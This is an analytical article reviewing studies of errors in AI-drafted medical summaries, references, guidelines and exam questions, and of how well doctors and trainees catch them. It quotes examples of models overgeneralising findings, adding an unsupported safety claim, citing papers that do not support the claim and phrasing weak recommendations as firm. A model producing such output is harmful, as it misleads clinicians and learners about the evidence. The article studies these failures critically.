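Each edit looks like ordinary tightening. In one example from the study, researchers had concluded that either of two once-weekly doses of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, without affecting their body mass index. Llama 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for these patients. It left out the doses, the 26 weeks and the placebo, and it added a claim about safety, which the researchers' conclusion had not mentioned.

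Peters and Chin-Yee tested the newer models in March 2025 on 100 medical abstracts. Twenty already contained a generalised conclusion, so a model could overgeneralise at most 80.

| Model | Overgeneralised after a simple request | After a request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71 | 73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48 | 61 |
| DeepSeek | 29 | 67 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26 | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22 | – |
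| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 | 8 |

Telling the models not to introduce any inaccuracies worsened the results for every model given that instruction except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to people thinking of a pink elephant because they were told not to, but they did not test that explanation.

They also compared the models with human writers. NEJM Journal Watch publishes short summaries of medical articles, written by experts for other doctors, and these were not significantly more generalised than the articles. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high for GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek combined as for the expert summaries. The abstract describes this as "nearly five times more likely", which overstates the result, because odds are not probabilities. If the experts had generalised in 40% of their summaries, for example, odds 4.85 times as high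 would mean about 76% for the models.

The study measured how far summaries departed from the originals, which does not show how many of their claims were false. A change of tense alone counted as a departure, and some of the broader claims may be true. Teaching also requires applying results beyond the patients in one trial. But someone has to decide how far a result extends, and readers of these summaries had no indication that the model had already broadened the findings.

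Newer models often did worse than older ones, but ChatGPT-4.5 did better than ChatGPT-4o, so the trend is a poor guide to today's models. In a follow-up, *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked 432 people, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 to rate research conclusions written as general claims, in the past tense or with a hedge. Laypeople rated the general claims as broader and more credible than most scientists did, and the two models rated them higher still. The laypeople had at most an undergraduate degree, as many students do. A specialist who writes that statins reduce heart attacks may therefore expect readers to supply limits that a student has never learned. The follow-up did not count errors in summaries, and nobody seems to have repeated the 2025 count with late-2026 models.

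### Genuine references that do not support the claim

Checking whether a reference supports a claim takes much longer than checking whether it exists. *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties* (Lotan, Omar and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,979 references from the medical search tool and found no confirmed fabrications, but did not test whether the references supported OpenEvidence's answers.

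Liang, Sheffield and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination*, tested whether trial reports supported what AI models wrote about them. Systematic reviewers routinely rate each trial's risk of bias, the chance that its design or conduct distorted the result, and give reasons. Liang and colleagues had GPT-5 and o3-mini, both from 2025, and the older GPT-3.5 do this for 97 trials from a Cochrane review. When they reduced the ratings to two categories, the models agreed with the human reviewers 90% to 98% of the time, but the trial reports supported only 60% to 65% of the models' statements. GPT-5 had the highest share of supported statements, at 64.3%.

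A model can therefore reach the same rating as an expert but justify it with something that isn't in the trial report. The true rate of support may be higher than 65%, because the checker was given only a few short passages from each report and could have missed evidence elsewhere. The checker was also GPT-5, so it was checking its own output. The statements were reasons for ratings rather than claims with references, so the figure does not show how often the references in an AI-drafted course would fail.

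Jin, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested references more directly in *Med-V1*. They had GPT-4o and GPT-5 answer 40 medical questions with citations, then looked up each cited paper in PubMed. A small model, Med-V1, judged whether the paper's title and abstract supported the claim. In five common citation styles, 43% to 56% of GPT-4o's references to real papers did not support the claim, compared with 45% to 53% of GPT-5's. When the researchers asked for only PubMed identifiers, GPT-5's failure rate rose to 86%. One identifier cited for a claim about skin moisturisers belonged to an article on imaging in keyhole surgery.

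The same tool produced a similar failure rate, about half, for published guidelines. When Jin and colleagues ran it on about 57,000 statements from guideline articles published between 2015 and 2025, it found support for only 54.2%. The comparison is loose because the guidelines covered different subjects, but it suggests that much of the apparent failure comes from checking abstracts when the support may be in the full text. People also disagree about what counts as support. Three annotators with biomedical training sorted 100 claims by whether an abstract supported them, contradicted them or did neither, and each matched the group's final answer in only 73 to 78 cases.

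*Accuracy Is Not Enough*, a 2026 article, reports that GPT-5 correctly answered 159 of 203 questions (78.3%) from an orthopaedic training exam, above the 73% average for fifth-year trainees. The researchers checked the references in 88 of the answers, half of them correct and half wrong, and found made-up or misrepresented references in 29 (33%). These faulty references appeared in 22 of the 44 wrong answers and 7 of the 44 correct ones. Because only 22% of all 203 answers were wrong, the 33% figure overstates the rate for the whole exam. Reweighting the results to match the full exam gives about 23%.

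The other 22 wrong answers had accurate references, so an editor who checked only the references would have approved them. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* reported an earlier test in which sources did not support 30% of statements by GPT-4 with a search tool. The tests used different questions and definitions of support, so comparing them cannot show whether newer models have improved.

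### Guideline drafts that overstate weak evidence

Guideline panels grade their recommendations. A strong recommendation applies to most suitable patients, while a weak one leaves more of the decision to the doctor and patient, often because there is little good evidence. A model can recommend the right treatment but give the recommendation the wrong grade.

Maida, Facciorusso and colleagues (2026), in *Risk of Guideline Overselling and Certainty Inflation in GPT-5 Responses*, tested GPT-5.2 in December 2025. They wrote a short patient case for each of 59 statements in four European guidelines on bowel cancer and polyps, and asked the model what current guidelines advised. Three specialists judged the answers.

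| Type of recommendation | Right content | Wording matched the strength and evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Strong (44) | 40 (90.9%) | 38 (86.4%) |
| Weak (15) | 14 (93.3%) | 5 (33.3%) |
| All (59) | 54 (91.5%) | 44 (74.6%) |

The model tended to phrase weak recommendations with firm words such as "should" where the panel had been cautious. When the prompt asked it to consider the strength of the recommendation and the quality of the evidence, the wording was appropriate in 56 of 59 answers. This prompt specified what to preserve, unlike the general request for accuracy in Peters and Chin-Yee's study.

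The test was small, with one answer per case, and the judges knew how strong each recommendation was. It also had no human comparison, so it does not show whether doctors working from memory would have done better.

*Lessons Learned From AI-Assisted Guideline Generation in Parastomal Hernia Repair* describes a similar tendency when a model drafts the recommendations itself. In this 2026 experiment, researchers gave publicly available models a fixed set of evidence and a formal method for writing guidelines, then compared the results with a European Hernia Society guideline on hernias beside a stoma, a surgical opening in the abdomen. The models closely reproduced several parts of the analysis, but where the evidence was very uncertain, the AI draft tended to make a conditional recommendation while the expert panel stayed neutral.

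The panel may have been wrong to stay neutral. A surgeon still has to choose an operation, and a recommendation clearly marked as tentative may be more useful than none. But staying neutral avoids the risk that a course author will later put a tentative recommendation on a slide without the word "conditional", making it seem stronger than it is.

Drafting a guideline that does not exist yet is a harder test. In *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance* (2026), researchers asked several models to predict an update to a guideline on peripheral T-cell lymphoma, a blood cancer, before it was published, so the finished text could not have been in their training data. The trial results were already public. The models' predictions were 36.7% to 40% accurate. The same models did well at extracting data from trials and finding errors, tasks in which a person can check each answer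 against a source.

The low score shows that a model with access to the trials cannot yet replace the panel. A course author who asks a model for the likely new guideline before it comes out would probably teach several recommendations that the panel did not make. The 60% of predictions that missed were not necessarily medically unsound, since panels weigh side effects, cost and local practice, and another group of experts might not have predicted the update perfectly either.

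### Exam questions and wrong answer keys

An exam question with clumsy wording or implausible wrong options makes a test less fair. A wrong answer key does more damage, because candidates lose marks for correct answers and anyone who revises from the key learns the error.

Researchers often judge exam questions by their difficulty and discrimination. Difficulty is the share of candidates who choose the answer marked as correct, and discrimination measures how much more often strong candidates choose it than weak ones. *Psychometric properties and detectability of GPT-4o–generated multiple-choice questions compared with human-authored items* (2026) reports on a 48-question mock exam on medical imaging. GPT-4o's questions, which experts had overseen, did not differ significantly from human-written ones on either measure, and candidates could not tell which were which. With so few questions,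 only a fairly large difference would have been statistically significant.

In other studies, human-written questions separated strong students from weak ones better than AI-written questions did. *Human Expertise Outperforms Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education Assessments* (2025) found this at one medical college when comparing teachers' questions with those from three AI tools. *Fine-Tuned Large Language Models for Generating Multiple-Choice Questions in Anesthesiology* (2026) cites an earlier comparison in neurophysiology in which ChatGPT-3.5's questions were about as difficult as the experts' but separated students less well. Newer models and expert editing might explain the better result for imaging, but the studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

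A question's discrimination index can reveal a wrong answer key, but only if strong candidates know the right answer. This table uses invented figures for a question where B is correct but the key lists C.

| What candidates learned | Strong candidates choosing C | Weak candidates choosing C | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct fact | 10% | 25% | −15 points |
| The same error as in the key | 80% | 40% | +40 points |

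In the first row, the negative value should prompt the exam board to review the question. In the second, the question looks excellent statistically because the best students have learned the error most thoroughly. This could happen if a provider used the same AI draft for the course and the test.

There seems to be no good estimate of how often current models write wrong answer keys. GPT-5's 22% error rate on the orthopaedic exam is a rough guide at best. It probably overstates the problem, because a model can start from a well-known fact when it writes a question but can't choose what an exam asks. The American Board of Family Medicine's test of GPT-4o showed that a question can look finished without a source anyone can check. An expert still needs to verify the key from an independent source, even when a question has good difficulty and discrimination figures.

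### How much harm AI advice could do

Error counts don't distinguish trivial errors from dangerous ones. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* describes a February 2025 audit of five chatbots on subjects from cancer to athletic performance. An incomplete answer may do no harm if the question is about athletic performance, but could delay treatment if it is about cancer.

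Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues tried to measure the potential harm in *First, do NOHARM* (2025), which they updated in 2026 with newer models. NOHARM has 100 cases based on questions that doctors at Stanford sent to specialists, plus 1,000 variants with changed details. For each case, three doctors rated possible actions from 1 to 9 according to whether the benefits outweighed the harms. A response had potential for severe harm if it recommended an action that all three rated 1 or omitted one that all three rated 9.

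In one case, a woman with advanced skin cancer had a severe reaction to her immunotherapy drug but wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her to an allergy specialist. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested going ahead with a slower infusion and drugs to prevent another reaction.

Wu and colleagues tested 20 recent models and four medical search tools. Their advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, and the medical search tools had the lowest rates. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than for any system tested. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as a missing test or follow-up appointment.

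In a randomised study, 101 American generalist doctors wrote better plans when they could consult GPT-5.4 than they did with ordinary resources, but leading models working alone scored higher still. The doctors often left out good advice that the chatbot had given them.

These percentages are not rates of injury to patients. An automated grader scored the responses and often counted advice as missing if the response implied it without stating it. NOHARM also tests advice about individual patients and contains no courses or guidelines. The high share of omissions is probably its most useful result for course authors, because a reviewer can look up a false statement but will notice a missing warning only if they already know what the text should contain.

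### Errors in human-written text

Guidelines had errors of this kind before language models could write them. In Jin and colleagues' audit of 57,000 statements from 6,152 guideline articles, Med-V1 flagged about 5% as contradicting the paper they cited. Two people checked 100 of the flagged statements and confirmed 32. If that share holds for the rest, about 1.5% of all the statements, or roughly 860, contradict their source. Med-V1 may also have missed some contradictions.

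More than half of the confirmed errors (17 of 32) concerned whether a treatment works. One guideline stated that exercise before knee replacement improved physical function 12 weeks after surgery, but the trial it cited had found no lasting benefit over those 12 weeks. A course author who trusted the guideline would have taught this error without using AI. Human-written texts also become outdated, as the European advice on beta-blockers did. GPT-5.6 Sol's success in recognising changed recommendations suggests that a model could help course providers find outdated advice, even if a person has to write the replacement.

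AI drafts sometimes compare well with what clinicians write. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had doctors check 450 AI-written notes of medical consultations, sentence by sentence. The doctors found 191 unsupported sentences and 1,712 omissions, or about 0.4 and 3.8 per note. Earlier research found at least one error and at least four omissions per human-written note, but the studies counted differently, so the comparison is rough. The AI results also depended heavily on the instructions. The versions that Asgari and colleagues compared in detail produced between 1 and 25 serious unsupported sentences per batch of 25 notes.

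*Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (2026) reports a Kenyan study in which raters scored clinicians' and language models' answers to primary care cases. On how well the answers followed medical guidelines, clinicians averaged 2.86 and the models between 4.25 and 4.72. OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, did best. The clinicians also scored lower than the models on avoiding harm.

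But a clinician who answers a test case or writes up a consultation has much less time than someone who writes a course. NEJM Journal Watch writers are more comparable to course authors, and they did better than the models, though the newest models in that comparison date from early 2025. In a fair test for course providers, experienced authors and a current model would draft the same lesson, and reviewers would not know which draft was which.

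## Whether expert reviewers catch the errors

Organisations that allow AI drafting usually rely on a qualified person to review the draft before anyone learns from it. The invented estimate of how many people a faulty course misleads was based on reviewers missing 40% of errors. In several experiments reviewers missed more than that, though they mostly had to judge quickly and without the sources.

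### Doctors who read false abstracts

*ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts* (Yesil, 2026) describes a study in the Journal of Medical Internet Research that tested 20 emergency doctors and trauma surgeons at four German hospitals. Each doctor read four research abstracts that GPT-5 had written. Half made accurate claims, and half made deliberately false claims with plausible explanations. The doctors rated each abstract and said whether they would act on it.

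| Abstracts | Would act on it | Would not |
|---|---|---|
| True (40 ratings) | 31 (77.5%) | 9 (22.5%) |
| False (40 ratings) | 23 (57.5%) | 17 (42.5%) |

The doctors gave true and false abstracts similar average scores for accuracy (3.15 and 2.88) and almost identical ones for structure and grammar. They were more willing to act on abstracts they had scored highly for accuracy, precision and structure, although those scores were little help in telling true abstracts from false ones.

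Willingness to act is an imperfect measure of belief. A careful doctor might believe an abstract and still not change treatment based on one study, which could explain some of the nine refusals. The 23 false abstracts that doctors would have acted on are harder to explain away, although the doctors had no full paper to check.

### If 5% of the abstracts were false

Half of the abstracts in the study were false, far more than anyone should expect in a real course. If 50 abstracts in 1,000 were false and doctors behaved as they did in the study, they would act on about 29 of the 50 false abstracts and 736 of the 950 true ones. False abstracts would then make up 3.8% of the 765 they acted on, compared with 5% if nobody had screened them.

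The screening removes 21 false abstracts and 214 true ones, about ten true abstracts for each false one. Its effect on the share of false abstracts depends on the ratio of the acceptance rates for true and false abstracts, 77.5% / 57.5%, or 1.35. Dividing the original odds of a false abstract (5 to 95) by this ratio gives the odds after screening. The study's 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.98 to 1.85, which puts the share of false abstracts after screening between 5.1% and 2.8%. With only 80 ratings, the study cannot rule out that reading the abstracts made no difference.

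The example also assumes that doctors stay equally alert when errors are rare. A reviewer who has read 19 sound abstracts in a row may well read the twentieth less carefully.

### Trainees and junior clinicians

*Integrating AI into clinical education* (2025) reports a larger test of 137 general practice trainees at four Chinese hospitals. GPT-4o had answered 386 questions from a medical exam and explained its answers. Experts found 87 responses with a wrong answer or a faulty explanation. The trainees then judged a set of responses, half of them faulty, in supervised groups so that they could not look anything up.

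The typical trainee accepted 86% of the sound responses and 74% of the faulty ones. Overall accuracy was 55%, compared with about 50% for guessing. The researchers excluded five questionnaires "with all correct answers". If these were perfect scores, including them would raise accuracy only to about 57%.

A trainee who accepts everything will accept all the sound responses, so the researchers also calculated d′, which measures how well a trainee tells sound responses from faulty ones, separately from their general readiness to agree. They converted the acceptance rates for sound and faulty responses into positions on the normal curve and subtracted the second from the first. The typical rates give 1.08 − 0.64 = 0.44, close to the average of 0.39 across trainees. Guessing gives 0, and a reviewer who accepts 95% of sound responses and 10% of faulty ones would score 2.9.

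| Reviewer | Accepts true claims | Accepts false claims | False share of accepted claims, starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| German doctors | 77.5% | 57.5% | 3.8% |
| Chinese trainees | 86% | 74% | 4.3% |
| Invented careful reviewer | 95% | 10% | 0.6% |

Trainees who often used AI tended to judge its answers more strictly. This does not necessarily make them better reviewers, because they may reject more correct answers as well as more wrong ones. Trainees were least accurate on the clinical cases, where GPT-4o also did worst, with experts accepting only 44.2% of its responses.

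Junior clinicians did even worse in a September 2026 study in npj Digital Medicine. Ashoo (2026), in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, reports that they detected 15.8% of the hallucinations in medical information from GPT-4o, and that 13% of them found none. They did no better when the clinical stakes were higher, so a course provider shouldn't assume that reviewers will check a drug dose more carefully than a disease's prevalence. The clinicians worked through simulated encounters, and Ashoo cautions against applying the result to experienced doctors.

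Experience may well help reviewers catch errors. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which wrong AI advice with a fluent explanation reduced laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by about 21%, while doctors' accuracy held steady. But those doctors were diagnosing a case and could compare the advice with their own view of it. Someone reviewing a course on an unfamiliar drug may have no view of their own to compare with the draft.

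### Errors that are easier to notice

How many errors reviewers catch also depends on the kind of error. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial at a children's emergency department in which doctors either assembled discharge documents from standard templates or edited drafts from a language model. It reports results for 117 children, 58 of them in the AI group. The doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts. They removed 18 of 22 unsupported additions but corrected only 6 of 22 abbreviations that the model had expanded wrongly.

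An unsupported addition can stand out because it tells the doctor something new about a child they have just examined. A wrongly expanded abbreviation is easier to miss because it puts a plausible medical term where the doctor expects one. For example, if a note uses "MS" for mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, and the draft has "multiple sclerosis", each word is spelled correctly and the sentence still makes sense. Hedges lost from a course are probably also easy to miss, because the sentence that remains looks complete.

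The raters found no seriously consequential discrepancies in the 117 final records, so the missed errors were mostly small. The number of edits is a poor measure of how well doctors review, because doctors in the trial changed most of the drafts and still left 16 of the 22 wrong expansions in place.

*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* compared summaries that junior doctors edited from AI drafts with ones they edited from other doctors' text. Senior doctors rated the two sets equal overall, and the AI-based summaries were more complete. But after editing, the AI-based summaries had slightly more unsupported statements, mostly minor ones such as events in the wrong order. The junior doctors made over 20% fewer edits to the AI drafts. Some of that difference reflects better drafts, but doctors may also check a draft less closely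 when it needs less work.

Only one of these studies had teachers review teaching material. In *Large language model-generated versus teacher-written objective structured clinical examination stations*, teachers assessed practical exam exercises without knowing who had written them. In these exercises, students examine or talk to someone playing a patient. The teachers judged all five teacher-written exercises ready to use, but only one of five from GPT-4o. They noticed inaccuracies and marking grids that did not match the learning objectives, and every assessor objected to an unsuitable chest X-ray. These reviewers could reject bad material, but we cannot tell how many errors they missed because nobody had planted a known number.

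### Three checks that reviewers often combine

If an AI-drafted course states that a drug halves the risk of stroke in people over 75, and cites a 2021 trial, a reviewer needs to check that the trial exists, that it found this result in people of that age, and that the result justifies teaching doctors to prescribe the drug. Ashoo sets out a similar sequence but combines the first two checks. Separating them is useful because software is much better at confirming that a source exists than at confirming what it says.

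| Check | What software can do | What a person still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The source exists | Search several databases in minutes | Look up flagged references, many of them genuine |
| The source supports the claim | Find the likely passage and flag apparent mismatches | Read the passage and compare patients, doses and outcomes |
| The conclusion follows | Find other studies and suggest objections | Weigh the evidence and decide what to teach |

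Software can do most of the first check, although a person still has to settle the many false alarms that Badalova and Mayr found.

The second check can be partly automated. A program can place the relevant passage beside each claim, so the reviewer doesn't have to search a 12-page paper for it. The program is less reliable at judging whether the two agree. In Jin and colleagues' audit of guidelines, people rejected most of the flagged contradictions they checked.

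Checking a second time entirely by hand is slow. Clinical Trials Arena reports that a well-trained clinician took an average of 92 minutes to label the errors in one AI-generated summary. At that rate, a course based on ten summaries would need about 15 hours of checking. The researchers tried an automated detector to save time, but it tended to report too many hallucinations.

Software can at most help with the third check. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a review of the research, concludes that automated measures can find obvious errors but cannot establish whether an answer is clinically appropriate. Experts find this hard too. In one study the review cites, they agreed only moderately on what type of hallucination an answer contained and how dangerous it was.

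*Large Language Models for Structured Critical Appraisal of Randomized Controlled Trials* (Olsson and Jiang, 2026) tested part of this check. Two second-year medical students assessed 12 trials with a standard checklist, once with GPT-4o's help and once without, and GPT-4o also assessed the trials alone. Two specialists marked the results, and no two of the three approaches differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. With two students and 12 trials, the study could have missed quite large differences. Matching a second-year student is also a low standard for someone approving a guideline.

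A text's conclusion can be wrong even when every reference is accurate, for instance if the model left out the trials that found no benefit. Ashoo notes that there is little direct evidence on how well doctors spot this kind of error. Ashoo also asks why anyone would use AI if the reader has to repeat the reasoning to check it. That objection is serious for a doctor who wants one answer but weaker for a course, because the provider can check the material once for thousands of learners.

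### What a committee might do better

The German doctors had only abstracts, and the Chinese trainees were not allowed to look anything up, so both studies tested whether people notice errors from memory. A guideline panel has months, access to the papers and members with different expertise. Nobody seems to have tested how many planted errors such a panel would find in an AI draft, so the miss rates above should not be applied to guideline panels.

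Adding more reviewers would not be enough without the sources. Suppose five reviewers each judge a claim independently at the German doctors' rates. The chance that all five accept a false claim is 0.575⁵, or about 6%, compared with 57.5% for one reviewer. But the chance that all five accept a true claim is 0.775⁵, or 28%, so at least one would object to 72% of true claims. Someone would then have to check the papers to find out which objections are right. In practice, the reviewers would not be independent, since an explanation that persuades one specialist will probably persuade a colleague with the same training.

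### The argument that human checkers lower accuracy

The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors think that adding a doctor to check an AI system will increasingly make its work worse. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes their JAMA essay, which cites a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. Combining people and AI improved results when people were better at the task, but the combination did significantly worse than AI alone when AI was better. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies also found that teams of doctors and AI did not outperform AI alone.

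Suppose, using invented figures, that a reviewer corrects 40% of a model's wrong answers but also changes 3% of its right answers to wrong ones.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers before review | 80.0% | 95.0% |
| Right answers that the reviewer spoils | −2.4 points | −2.9 points |
| Wrong answers that the reviewer corrects | +8.0 points | +2.0 points |
| Right answers after review | 85.6% | 94.2% |

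A reviewer who improves a weaker model's answers can make a stronger model's answers less accurate, because the stronger model leaves fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil. If a model is right 95% of the time, a reviewer improves its accuracy only if the share of wrong answers they correct is more than 19 times the share of right answers they spoil (95 / 5).

Emanuel and colleagues blame algorithm aversion, in which people override a machine even after learning that it is more accurate. They also blame the loss of skills that doctors stop practising, which researchers have documented among specialists who use AI during colonoscopies. The evidence on aversion is mixed. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) describes a randomised study in which internal medicine faculty adopted advice at nearly the same rate whether they believed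 it came from AI or from a human specialist. The German doctors seem to have been both too trusting and too sceptical, since they would have acted on most of the false abstracts and declined to act on more than a fifth of the true ones.

The essay acknowledges that most of its evidence comes from simulated cases and that doctors alone matched or beat AI in a few recent studies. Two of its authors have a financial interest in medical AI. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI. Their interests are a reason to read the predictions carefully, but they do not affect the results of the meta-analysis.

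### Whether the argument applies to editing a course

Most of the essay's examples concern diagnosis and treatment decisions. The closest test of editing is *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025). Six emergency doctors in Seoul wrote discharge notes for 50 cases, first by hand and then by editing drafts from a small language model. Three other doctors scored the notes from 1 to 5 without knowing how each was written.

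| | Written by hand | AI draft, unedited | AI draft after editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.03 | 4.34 | 4.23 |
| Correctness | 4.20 | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Conciseness | 4.11 | 3.98 | 4.23 |
| Clinical usefulness | 3.85 | 4.16 | 4.17 |

The doctors' edits made the draft notes slightly less complete and less correct, as Emanuel and colleagues would predict. But the losses were small, and they were no longer significant when Song and colleagues counted only each rater's first look at a case. The raters also agreed rather poorly about correctness. The doctors shortened the notes, so some of the lost completeness may have been deliberate.

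The average scores also don't show the most important edit. One draft described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors removed this description, and the least experienced left it in. In a course, removing one invented treatment could matter more than a small loss of completeness across every page. The doctors took a median of 32 seconds per note, so the study provides little evidence about what an editor could do in an afternoon.

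The argument also requires AI alone to be better than people at writing courses, which is unclear. In Peters and Chin-Yee's study, the experts at NEJM Journal Watch overgeneralised less than the models did. Teachers also wrote better exam exercises than GPT-4o. If people are still better at this work, the meta-analysis suggests that combining them with AI should help. But those comparisons used models from 2025 or earlier, and a current model might outperform people.

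Even with a stronger model, a course editor doesn't have to weigh every mistake equally. If teaching a false claim does ten times as much harm as losing a true one, the reviewer in the invented example is well worth having, because the errors they correct count for 20 points and the right answers they spoil count for about 3. But losing a true sentence could do as much damage as adding a false claim if the sentence warns about a drug interaction.

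The argument is most convincing against editors who change a sentence because it sounds wrong to them. If editors had to open the source before changing a claim, they should introduce fewer errors, and they should catch more if they also had to open it before approving a claim. A provider could test this by planting errors in a draft, then counting how many the editors fix and how many correct sentences they make wrong. The provider would need to list the planted errors and remove any that remain before releasing the course.

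## What clinicians and students learn from wrong AI output

A false claim that gets past reviewers does harm only if learners absorb it. Most experiments test people while the wrong advice is still in front of them. This measures how much the advice misleads them, which is not quite the same as what they learn from it. A few experiments take the AI away and test the same people again, usually within minutes.

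### Students who read false explanations

*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested 111 medical students on 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US licensing exam. The students had finished their foundation courses but had not started their main hospital placements. One group of 37 saw only the questions. A second group also saw a correct AI-written explanation for each question, and a third saw a false one, which often argued from true premises to a wrong answer. The results below come from *Study: AI misinformation 'significantly' lowers diagnostic accuracy in novice medical students* (Solan, 2026).

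| | No explanation | Correct explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 21% | 23% | 9% |
| Share of wrong answers that matched the option the false explanation favoured | 25% | 30% | 70% |
| Average confidence (out of 3) | 1.42 | 1.90 | 1.92 |

Students who read false explanations got 91% of the questions wrong. About 64% of their answers, or 70% of the wrong ones, were the option the explanation argued for. Students without an explanation picked that option about 20% of the time.

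Reading an explanation, whether correct or false, made students more confident. Students who read correct explanations were surer of their right answers than of their wrong ones, but those who read false explanations were about equally sure of both, so they could not have used their doubts to decide what to look up.

Teng and colleagues conclude that false explanations harm novices more than correct ones help them. But the students seem to have been guessing. If each question had five options, guessing would get 20% of answers right and put 25% of the wrong answers on each wrong option, which is almost exactly how the group without explanations scored. It is odd, then, that false explanations moved 44% of answers while correct ones added only two points, since a student who will follow an explanation to a wrong answer should also follow one to the right answer. Perhaps the correct explanations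 were less explicit about which option to choose. The finding that false explanations mislead novices seems much better supported than the finding that correct ones don't help.

Other studies did find a benefit. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial, students with a language model made more accurate diagnoses than either students without one or the model alone. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, asked 185 second-year students to rank the possible diagnoses for a case before and after they used a chatbot. Accuracy rose overall, with 65 students improving, but 26 got worse even though all the students had first heard a lecture on AI's limitations. Both the students who improved and those who got worse rated the chatbot as more influential than did the students whose accuracy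 stayed the same. They seem to have known that it had changed their minds, but not whether the change was for the better. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how many students would have changed their rankings on a second look without the chatbot.

### Doctors who had taken a course on AI

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Qazi and colleagues looked for it among 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which covered how to evaluate a model's answers critically. In their trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations if they wanted. Half of the doctors had access to the original recommendations, while the other half had access to a version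 in which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six cases.

Graders who did not know which group each doctor was in scored the doctors' reasoning. Doctors who received the unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and those who received advice with planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points. Doctors put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases with the unaltered advice and 76.1% with the planted errors.

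These averages include the three cases without errors. If the planted errors did not affect scores on those three cases, the doctors who received the errors scored about 62% on the faulty cases (2 × 73.3 − 84.9), 23 points lower than the other group's average. On the same assumption, they still put the right diagnosis first in about 62% of the faulty cases. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on doctors who read the errors was probably larger. Every doctor in the trial could use ChatGPT, so the trial cannot show whether a tool that is wrong in half of the cases is worse than no tool.

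Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that any wrong information would lower doctors' accuracy, whatever its source. The trial can't rule this out, because no group received the same errors from a colleague or a textbook. Their objection is probably right, since the internal medicine faculty described earlier were about as ready to take advice from AI as from a human specialist.

If so, "automation bias" may be the wrong name for some of what the trial measured, but the risk to learners is the same. People who take a course often don't know whether a person or an AI drafted it. Their chance of learning something false depends on how many errors remain in the text and how convincing those errors are.

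Qazi and colleagues then tested a way to reduce the effect. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained planted serious errors in three of the cases. One group was also told how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test, and saw a score and a red, amber or green light beside each recommendation. The light was based on ratings from three models from different developers. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the doctors who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

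The trial does not separate the effect of the general accuracy figure from that of the lights. It may also have favoured the lights, because ChatGPT did not make the planted errors itself. If it had, the three raters might have made the same mistake, and the light beside the wrong answer would have been green.

Simply asking doctors to think about how much they trust the AI seems to do little. In *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, doctors who did this were no more accurate than doctors who did not. They overestimated the system's accuracy by about 30% and had no information that could have corrected their estimate.

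### Experience and the order of advice

The dermatology research mentioned earlier, in which false explanations misled laypeople but not doctors, seems to conflict with the Pakistani trial. An early version, Xu, Hu and colleagues' *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025), describes one of the experiments, in which 623 laypeople each judged whether 12 photographs showed a harmless mole or melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The AI was right about ten photographs and wrong about two. Some participants also read a language model's explanation of each verdict, which raised their accuracy by 13.4 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 21.1 points when it was wrong.

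Their average still rose by 7.7 points, because they gained 13.4 points on each of the ten cases the AI got right and lost 21.1 on each of the two it got wrong. Of all the explanation types in the experiment, this one produced both the largest overall gain and the largest loss on the two wrong cases. A course provider that looked only at learners' average scores would see an improvement and miss the error that most of them had accepted.

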